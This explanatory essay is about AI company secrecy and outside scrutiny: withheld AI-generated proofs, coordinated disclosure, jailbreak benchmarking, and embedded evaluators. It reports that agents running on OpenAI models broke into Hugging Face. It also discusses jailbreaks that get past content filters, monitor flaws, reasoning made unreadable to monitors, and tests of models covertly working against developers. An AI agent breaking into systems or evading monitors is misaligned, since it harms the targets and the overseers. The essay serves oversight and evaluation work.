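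Outsiders could judge whether a company is keeping secrets for safety or for business by looking at cases where the two motives would lead it to act differently. A company worried only about speeding up its rivals could safely give the details to a regulator or an academic who builds no models. OpenAI said it planned to share more with third parties who could advise it on the balance between secrecy and scientific value, so whether it did would be evidence of its motive. A company worried about a race should also accept some disadvantage to itself, such as a later launch. Once other developers have published equally advanced methods, the safety reason largely disappears, and a company that still kept its own secret would probably be protecting its business.

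### The mathematical results of 2026

By comparison, OpenAI gave reasons unrelated to danger for withholding some of its mathematical results from autumn 2026.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presented an unreleased model's solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. The company published a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof's logic. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) described the argument that followed as a core question of trust: whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

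Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and a colleague at Anthropic had put their drafts on the problem into Codex, an OpenAI tool. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he asked OpenAI whether the model had trained on these sessions or had access to them. Employees told him that it did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer. He accused nobody and wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the data. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI denies the model drew on his work. A company would deny this whether or not it was true, and outsiders cannot check because only OpenAI has the training records.

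More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics, then signed an open letter. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes their complaint that companies rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work. OpenAI's response led to an advisory group of nine mathematicians, AGMAI. Hairer writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that its members are unpaid and free to criticise any company in public. They soon did so in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which drew on more than 600 survey replies and asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. This is good evidence of the group's independence, because a group that OpenAI controlled would be unlikely to make that request.

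On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. The blogger thezvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had tried about 4,000 problems and that OpenAI later withdrew three of the manuscripts. *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*, published by Tom's Hardware, criticizes OpenAI for withholding the model's name and the prompts, against AGMAI's advice, although thezvi quotes part of the main prompt.

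Three weeks later the company announced more results. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that it published the AI's output in mathematics and computer science but left the release of the physics material to an outside group of five physicists. The physics material included a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. The group said it wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

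OpenAI clearly did not choose what to keep secret based on how dangerous it was. The results it published immediately included a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that certain problems have no fast solution. Encryption relies on some problems being hard, so this was the result that could most plausibly have affected security. The withheld proof concerned a theory whose predictions physicists already trust.

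OpenAI explained the timing by saying that the proof was long and complex, so it had waited for the Lean version, which it finished on 16 October. The mathematician Woit (2026) quotes this statement in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* and objects that it left readers guessing what exactly OpenAI had proved. If OpenAI had only wanted to avoid spreading mistakes, it could have postponed the announcement too. Instead, it announced the result on 26 October and left the proof with the committee, which fits a desire for publicity better than a concern about errors. On the other hand, it gave up control over the release and said it would claim no academic credit. Checking first was also reasonable after mathematicians had criticised it for releasing hundreds of manuscripts without checking them thoroughly.

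On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied and published the Lean code, about a million lines, but still not the written proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that nobody had given a reason for withholding it. The written proof mattered because a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge had already shown that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes solution did not match the accompanying paper. The team could discover this only because OpenAI had published both.

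The committee released the rest after about a month of secrecy, citing the controversy. It said it had not asked for the material and had felt obliged to check an important claim before distributing it. Woit (2026) replied in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that OpenAI had already publicised the claim, so the committee had only stopped people from challenging it. One of his readers compared this to a preprint site posting the title and abstract of an extraordinary paper but withholding the paper.

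Once Woit could read the material, he found that OpenAI's construction had no Higgs field, which is an essential part of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles. OpenAI had announced a "unified completion" of that theory, and Woit called the announcement a publicity stunt that might help the company sell shares. Woit is a harsh critic, but anyone can now check whether the Higgs field is there. Other experts thought more highly of the Yang–Mills proof itself, which the physicist Edward Witten called a "very important milestone".

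The affair may also have made other people more secretive. *Getting Access* (Woit, 2026) reports, partly from hearsay, that a physics workshop limited some panels to academics because participants feared AI companies would take their ideas and exploit them with better models. Jim Portegies, a mathematician in Eindhoven, told Scientific American that when AI proofs are involved "we retreat behind closed doors" because of the commercial interest.

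### Openness without trust

OpenAI's largest release, of 722 manuscripts, did not win over its critics. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) called the manuscripts "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. When Woit finally saw the physics proof, he trusted OpenAI less than before, though he now had better grounds for his distrust.

O'Neill observed in her lectures that institutions had become far more open without becoming more trusted. A flood of unsorted information can leave people more confused, and an institution can publish a great deal and still mislead. She therefore thinks that deception, rather than secrecy, undermines trust. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2017) discusses a similar doubt from the legal scholar Mark Fenster, who thinks the public is too dispersed and too overloaded with information for transparency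 alone to transform government. The federation replies that some disclosures plainly work, such as a timely warning about contaminated land or water.

O'Neill's argument is a good reason not to expect openness alone to create trust. It is a weaker reason to withhold evidence, because people often need that evidence to discover a deception. If the company in the running example publishes a misleading safety claim, the researcher's test results would expose it.

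The philosopher Stephen John argues in *Epistemic Trust and the Ethics of Science Communication* (2018) against treating transparency as a general rule for scientists who address the public. Many people have a false picture of how science works. If they imagine that researchers are always detached and agree with each other, seeing how research is actually done may persuade them that something is wrong when nothing is. John discusses the emails that hackers took from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia in 2009. Critics treated ordinary discussion between colleagues as proof of fraud, but later inquiries found none.

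A company that hides a failed safety test because the public would misunderstand it could appeal to John's argument. But one of the East Anglia inquiries criticised the scientists for not being open enough with people who had asked for their data, so secrecy may have contributed to the suspicion. The public can also rely on climate scientists without seeing everything, because many rival groups can examine each other's evidence, whereas it is possible that nobody outside an AI company has seen its test records.

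In *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2021), C. Thi Nguyen argues that experts often have reasons that non-experts can't follow, so if they must justify every decision to the public, they will either invent reasons that sound good or make only the decisions that are easy to explain. Suppose a tester who has read model transcripts for years senses that a new model is concealing something, but can't yet say why. If she has to publicly defend delaying its release, she may ignore her hunch and rely on a test with a clear score, even if she knows the test is worse.

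Nguyen accepts that transparency exposes bias and corruption, and thinks the tension between transparency and expertise has no neat solution. He mainly objects to justifying expert decisions to outsiders who lack the expertise. That objection hardly applies to showing the transcripts to other testers, who might share the hunch or explain it away.

### Experiments on openness and trust

Experiments can test whether open research practices raise public trust. Rosman and colleagues (2022), in *Open Science and Public Trust in Science*, surveyed 504 members of the German public and then ran an experiment with 588. They asked whether people trust research more when scientists make their materials, data and code available. They also tested whether this openness offsets the distrust people feel when a private company funds the research.

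Openness increased trust in both studies, though less consistently in the experiment. But the team found no evidence that it offset the effect of private funding. This finding is the most relevant to AI companies, whose safety research is usually about their own products.

Schneider and colleagues (2022) tested badges that journals print on papers to show that the authors shared their data or materials. In separate experiments with 270 students, 250 scientists and 257 members of the public, they compared papers with badges, papers visibly marked as lacking them, and papers that gave no information. The badges affected how much people trusted the authors. Wingen and colleagues (2020) found that people's trust fell when they learned that many findings in psychology fail when other researchers repeat the experiments. Telling them that psychologists had become more transparent did not detectably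 restore it, though the team could not rule out a small effect.

These results suggest that openness can increase trust in a researcher with no obvious conflict of interest, but does little to restore trust once people have a reason for suspicion. However, they measure only trust, not whether it was deserved. A reader who sees a badge may trust a paper more without opening the data, which may be full of errors. It can also be reasonable to keep distrusting a company that publishes its data if nobody independent has examined them.

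### Does secrecy make organisations worse?

Secrecy might also make an organisation less trustworthy. Kantrowitz (1989), an engineer who had run a large research laboratory, developed this idea from a remark by the physicist Niels Bohr that openness is a democracy's best weapon. Kantrowitz conceded that openness also helps a country's enemies, but thought that in a long peacetime rivalry it helps the open country more.

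Kantrowitz distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone important, from "cherished errors", which powerful people want to keep for reasons of prestige, politics or money. Critics in open science attack cherished errors at meetings and in journals, but those in a secret project have to win an internal political fight, usually against people with more power. He also noticed, as Millidge did in alignment research, that access to secrets brings status.

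He thought the damage grows with time. When employees see a colleague use secrecy to hide waste or get ahead of a rival without consequences, they do the same. A new organisation can escape this for a while because its staff bring their habits from open institutions, which is how he explained the success of secret research in the Second World War. The public eventually hears about a secret organisation's early successes, while its later failures stay hidden, so people may go on trusting it long after it has declined.

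The pattern might fit an AI company whose founders came from universities and whose later staff have only ever worked in secrecy. But Kantrowitz offered few examples and admitted that scientists like him start with a strong bias towards openness.

One reply, from a forum discussion of his essay, is that secret organisations have lasted for decades without obviously getting worse. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, did not seem dramatically less capable in the 1980s than in the 1950s. The harm from secrecy may stay constant rather than grow, in which case a country could reasonably continue to accept it. Outsiders cannot easily judge this, however, because a secret agency can hide its failures, and larger budgets may have made up for any decline. Private companies also develop products in secret without collapsing, but customers expose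 a bad product much sooner than they would expose a false safety claim.

The NSA probably led the field in at least one important area. Differential cryptanalysis attacks a cipher by encrypting pairs of slightly different messages and studying how the results differ. Academics published it around 1990. IBM had known about it since 1974, when it was designing a cipher that became an American government standard, and the NSA, which advised on the design, probably knew too. IBM made the cipher resistant to the attack but did not explain how, and some cryptographers suspected that the NSA had planted a secret weakness. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, wrote in 1994 that they had kept quiet after talking to the NSA, because an explanation would have revealed the attack and the United States would have lost its lead in cryptography.

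The suspicion was wrong about that part of the cipher, but it wasn't foolish, since the NSA had also persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break. For about fifteen years, outsiders could not tell which changes protected them. They began to find out when academics without access to the agency's secrets discovered the attack independently. Kantrowitz recommended funding more research of this kind, which would be cheap, unclassified and separate from the secret programmes, so that the public could judge a secret project's claims without learning its secrets.

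## How outsiders can check what is withheld

IBM kept its reasons for the design secret, but the American government published every step of the cipher. Academics could therefore attack it for years, and once they discovered differential cryptanalysis, they could measure how well the cipher resisted that technique. They could not have done this if the design had been secret too.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

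Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers had wanted designs that would stay secure even if published. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. The best known, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must stay secure if the enemy captures it. Only the key, a short piece of information that the sender and receiver agree on, has to stay secret. An army that loses a cipher machine can change its key in minutes, but it can't redesign all its machines each time.

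Relying on a design's secrecy to protect a system is called security by obscurity. The chip maker NXP did this with the Mifare Classic, which was used in public transport cards in London and the Netherlands. In 2007 and 2008 researchers worked out the secret cipher, partly by photographing the chip's circuits under a microscope, and found it so weak that they could copy cards. A team at Radboud University in Nijmegen warned NXP and planned to publish several months later. NXP sued to stop publication and lost, because the court held that the damage came from selling a flawed chip rather than from describing the flaw. Keeping the cipher secret had mainly hindered outsiders who could have warned NXP earlier.

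The principle applies fairly directly to the safeguards around an AI model. Suppose testers who know nothing about a company's content filter get 5% of harmful requests past it, and the company then gives them a full description. If they now succeed 6% of the time, the company can publish the description with little added risk. If they succeed 60% of the time, it has reason to keep the description secret for now and even more reason to build another filter.

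Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't imply that the university researcher should publish her recipe, because he was writing about security systems and the recipe is a tool for breaking them. Test questions are more like his keys, since they work only while developers haven't seen them and testers can replace them after a leak.

### Coordinated disclosure

For break-in tools, computer security has a separate custom called coordinated disclosure:

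1. A researcher reports a flaw privately to the software maker.
2. The maker confirms it and writes a patch.
3. They publish the flaw after users have had time to install the patch.
4. If the maker does nothing, the researcher publishes anyway when a deadline passes.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software made by Google and other companies, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. The deadline matters because a company that faces no threat of publication can acknowledge a report and then ignore it for years.

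The custom depends on somebody being able to fix the flaw. If the researcher's recipe works on models that people have already downloaded, waiting 90 days makes publishing it no safer. She may also have to warn five companies instead of one, which gives the recipe four more chances to leak. A fix is also harder to verify than a software patch, because a company might train its model to resist her exact recipe while a slightly different one still works.

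She could partly solve this by disclosing the problem and the recipe separately. After 90 days she would announce that the company's claim is too strong, whatever the company had done. She would release the recipe only when outside testers agreed that the main services could block it, which might never happen. The company would then have a deadline for correcting its claim, and criminals would gain much less from what she published.

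### Navaie's code for alignment research

Coordinated disclosure deals with one flaw at a time. Navaie proposes a code for the whole field, with eight principles and a three-level rubric for scoring how well a paper meets them. Besides the four disclosure levels, the code has a procedure for judging claims that something is hazardous and seven mechanisms to stop people gaming the rules.

Navaie's code governs the research record, meaning the documents and evidence behind a safety claim, and aims to let reviewers, funders and affected communities inspect and contest it. The code does not certify any AI system as safe. That limit is sensible because no finite set of tests can cover everything a general-purpose model might do, but a journal can require authors to say what they left out and who has checked it.

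The adjudication procedure addresses Millidge's complaint that nobody can refute a hazard claim without seeing the idea, because it requires an author to persuade someone else that her result is dangerous. How much this helps depends on who the adjudicators are. Employees of the company making the claim may agree too readily to keep the recipe secret, and perhaps the test scores too, while members of a university committee may know too little about cyberattacks to judge. The safeguards against gaming also matter, because a company nervous about disclosure could assign a result to any of the three levels more restrictive than the most open one.

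A laboratory that adopted the code by itself would be at a disadvantage, because its rivals could keep publishing faster with less evidence. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem and looks to institutions to solve it.

The case for the code rests partly on the pilot in which none of ten alignment papers cited an independent check. Only one of the ten met the pilot's standard for transparency and disclosure. If none of n papers cites a check, the upper limit of Navaie's 95% confidence interval for the share that do is z²/(n + z²), where z is 1.96. For ten papers, that is 27.8%. Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in the field. That follows only if the ten papers are typical and their single coder made no mistakes, because the interval doesn't account for an unrepresentative sample or coding errors. Navaie has registered a study of at least thirty papers with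 two coders. If it also found none in thirty papers, the upper limit would fall to about 11%.

In a separate audit of eight alignment papers, coders applying the rubric reached a kappa of 0.79, meaning their agreement was 79% of the way from chance to perfect. People can evidently apply the rubric consistently. This agreement doesn't show whether papers that score well contain fewer errors, which would take years to find out.

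### Public scores and private attacks

MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, already practises something like graded disclosure. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. It compared each model's answers to 264 harmful requests, in eleven categories, with the model's answers to disguised versions. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the disguised ones.

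The team published its aggregate results and an outline of its methods. It withheld the exact prompts, reusable templates, code and detailed settings, but kept the evidence so that authorised auditors and trusted researchers could review it under controls. All the attacks came from earlier papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so a determined attacker could collect many of them. Withholding the set means attackers have to do that work themselves, and it stops developers from training their models on the test.

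Readers can use aggregate figures to estimate results that aren't reported. Across the eight models, the rate of unsafe answers was on average 7.57 percentage points higher under attack than without an attack. The gap was about 21 points for the three smaller models. If every model counts equally, the gap for the five larger ones must have averaged about half a point below zero, meaning they gave slightly fewer unsafe answers under attack.

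The published figures aren't enough to explain this strange result. Maple and colleagues suggest that the larger models may be robust, may have misunderstood the disguised requests, or may have refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. The automated judges may also have made mistakes, since they tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. Someone with the prompts and answers could probably work out which explanation is right in an afternoon, but only an approved reviewer can get them. This arrangement works well for checking whether the team calculated its scores honestly, but less well for attracting outsiders who might have another explanation.

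The team also consulted industry partners before deciding what to publish. These partners may know best which details are dangerous, but some of them sell AI models.

### The dispute over embedded evaluators

Outsiders can benchmark models that they can run themselves, but they need a company's permission to check its unreleased models and internal records. In autumn 2026 the leading American companies promised to give that permission to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its internal systems.

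The promises followed an incident in July, when agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", as Reuters later reported. Days afterwards, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them access similar to that of employees.

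More than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, soon signed an open letter setting out what they thought such promises required, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on 18 September. They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, no pay tied to their findings, protection against retaliation, and the same access as highly privileged employees. They also asked for several evaluating organisations at each company and openness about methods and terms. They accepted redactions to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security and public safety, but only through a time-limited process.

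On 13 October, however, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control in private negotiations over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Two unnamed people told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said that Anthropic's position seemed to have softened by 8 October.

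Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want approval over the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Neither reply quite contradicts the report. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval in some cases, and OpenAI may not need to approve the full text if it can redact whatever it considers confidential.

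Companies had some reason to fear leaks, since an evaluator might visit one company in March and its rival in June. But METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, was already handling confidential material under its own rules. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within the organisation. The companies were considering tougher measures, such as having employees watch the evaluators work and forbidding anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would protect secrets but make it harder for an evaluator to notice that two companies' models fail in the same way.

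On 14 October METR proposed its own terms, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work at the company. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. These same two motives made OpenAI's silence about GPT-4 hard to interpret, and the evaluators are supposed to help outsiders tell them apart.

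Reuters described three tiers of access. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. Third-tier evaluators have similar publication rights and access like an employee's. Only METR was in this tier. Six of its people had company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

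A week later METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, reported on their pilot at OpenAI, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. These terms were stricter than the ones OpenAI had described to Reuters nine days before, but the evaluators said they expected more openness next time.

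On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise to give them access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two groups seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards existed yet for such work, that it expected to deepen these relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to people not on an approved list.

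The terms for publishing differ a good deal:

| Arrangement | What the company controls | What evaluators can tell readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier | Whether the report appears | Only what the company approves |
| Anthropic, second and third tiers | Narrowly defined redactions | That they disagree, without revealing the content |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Redactions to a broad summary | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
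| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect the conclusions |

### One withheld paragraph

Suppose the company in the running example embeds evaluators on the terms METR has at Anthropic. The evaluators repeat the university researcher's experiment on an unreleased model. In one paragraph of their draft, they report that extra training raised the number of completed simulated attacks from 0 in 20 to 14 in 20. In the same paragraph, they give the training settings and guess that a feature of the model's architecture is responsible.

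The last part can only be a guess, because even the evaluators don't have access to the architecture. So far, only the evaluators have read the paragraph. They send the draft to the company, which can't stop the report but asks them to remove the whole paragraph.

The request has to fit a permitted category. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. The guess about architecture might fit the last category. The training settings are dangerous rather than proprietary, and responsible evaluators would probably leave them out without being asked. The score of 14 out of 20 doesn't obviously fit any category, and it is the part that shows the company's claim is too strong.

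If the company insists, the evaluators can make the dispute public. They might write that the company removed a paragraph about extra training, and that they agree with it about the settings but see no good reason to hide the scores, though they are not allowed to publish the scores themselves. METR has published similar descriptions. After it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed the kinds of material it had redacted, such as longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions. In a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and judged the redactions by published criteria, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons.

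Readers can infer something even when the evaluators don't object to a redaction. Suppose readers think there is a 30% chance that the redaction hides something that would change the report's conclusion. They expect the evaluators to object 80% of the time if it does and 10% of the time if it doesn't. An objection should raise their estimate to 77%, and no objection should lower it to about 9%. Silence is weaker evidence if the evaluators are afraid to object because they might lose access. If they would object to a misleading redaction only 30% of the time, their silence should lower the estimate only to 25%.

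Outside critics can also use an objection to decide where to look. A customer can ask the company for the missing scores, and a university team can try extra training on the released model. Criminals can use the same information, so the evaluators have to word the objection carefully.

The paragraph would be handled differently under other terms. Under the summer pilot's terms, readers would know that OpenAI could redact the summary, but the evaluators could not point to this paragraph on their own authority. At Apollo the problem might arise sooner. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions the 14 successes in conversation and OpenAI declines to attest to them, Apollo has to reproduce the result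 or leave it out, though it can say that OpenAI declined.

A company can avoid disputes over redactions by leaving material out of a report in the first place. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed part of an Anthropic report that contained no redactions for METR to comment on. The report relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that it only summarised, and METR did not review whether leaving out the details was appropriate. The right to contest redactions is therefore incomplete unless it also covers evidence that the company summarises or omits. Evaluators may also use discretion about which redactions they mention. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies could redact their own nonpublic information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

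Cryptography offers an easy way to detect later tampering with a withheld paragraph. The evaluators can run the unredacted report through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and publish the string. Nobody can recover the report from the string, and in practice nobody can write a different report that produces the same one. If the company releases the full text in 2030, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the text is unchanged, though not that it is true. If the evaluators hash only a short paragraph, they need to add some random characters first, because otherwise an outsider could guess likely wordings until one matched.

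### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' independence, because banks can't choose or remove their examiners, while AI companies choose their evaluators, set the terms and can decline to invite them back. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

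Payment is the easier problem. METR's *Featured Research* says METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. Other evaluators are closer to the companies. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the offer down, which suggests some independence, but it would have trouble meeting the open letter's condition that evaluators do no other significant business with the company they evaluate.

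Even unpaid evaluators want companies to invite them back. The best evidence of this comes from METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI first gave the researchers two days on site, but they ended up spending six days there over three trips. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after they had pointed out gaps. Reuters reports that OpenAI redacted nonpublic information, and that METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. The researchers stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

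To their credit, they admit to a pressure that a contract can't remove. An evaluator with full editorial control may still soften its wording so that the company will invite it back. Laws requiring companies to admit evaluators would help, as would a rule that someone other than the company chooses them. The company then couldn't reject an evaluator for being blunt or refuse a return visit.

Employees face stronger pressure. OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information in dealings with an outsider. It told The Wall Street Journal that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns (*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*). The researchers dispute OpenAI's account and say it never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Whoever is right, an engineer who has heard the story may hesitate to tell an embedded evaluator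 something awkward for the company.

### What stays off limits

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that the usual problem is broader than redaction. They write that external evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. Evaluators therefore can't contest the redaction of material they never saw. The paper also notes that the European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

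Model architecture is the most important thing that Anthropic keeps from METR. The company says that such details have a high risk of leaking, and they would be valuable to a rival. They may also matter for safety. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so monitors can read it. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired say they had warned the company about possible new architectures that could make its systems more capable but harder to understand or control. An evaluator without access to the architecture could notice that a finished model's reasoning had become unreadable, but would find it hard to warn anyone while the company was still designing the model.

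As a compromise, the company could let one or two evaluators see the architecture under stricter rules, such as a ban on joining a competitor for a few years. The evaluators could then say publicly whether the architecture makes monitoring harder, without explaining how. Outsiders would have to trust the evaluators' word, as they already have to trust the company's.

Lack of time can limit outside checks as much as secrecy does. In the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers had so much material to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than people, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI.

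### Can one evaluator replace many critics?

Six capable people with an employee's access can find things that a million readers of a published summary would miss. But they share an employer and probably many assumptions, and the reviewer calculation suggested that an outsider adds more than another expert with the same blind spot. OpenAI's four groups won't necessarily solve this, because each studies a different subject. Apollo, for example, will test four claims about whether models covertly work against their developers, while Transluce examines the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. This fits the recommendation in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. This focus makes each assessment more precise, but most claims are still checked by only one outside team.

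Having two teams examine the same claim separately would also show roughly how much both had missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by marking and releasing one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws in a monitoring system, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about four remain. If the teams tend to miss the same flaws, the true number will be higher. The company could publish the three counts without describing any of the flaws.

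The signatories of the open letter wanted something similar, with several organisations at each company and freedom to report where their conclusions differ. They said embedded evaluation should complement, not replace, broader access for independent researchers. The university researcher needed no special access to find what the company had missed. An embedded team that had agreed its scope with the company beforehand might have spent four months testing only the model as sold.
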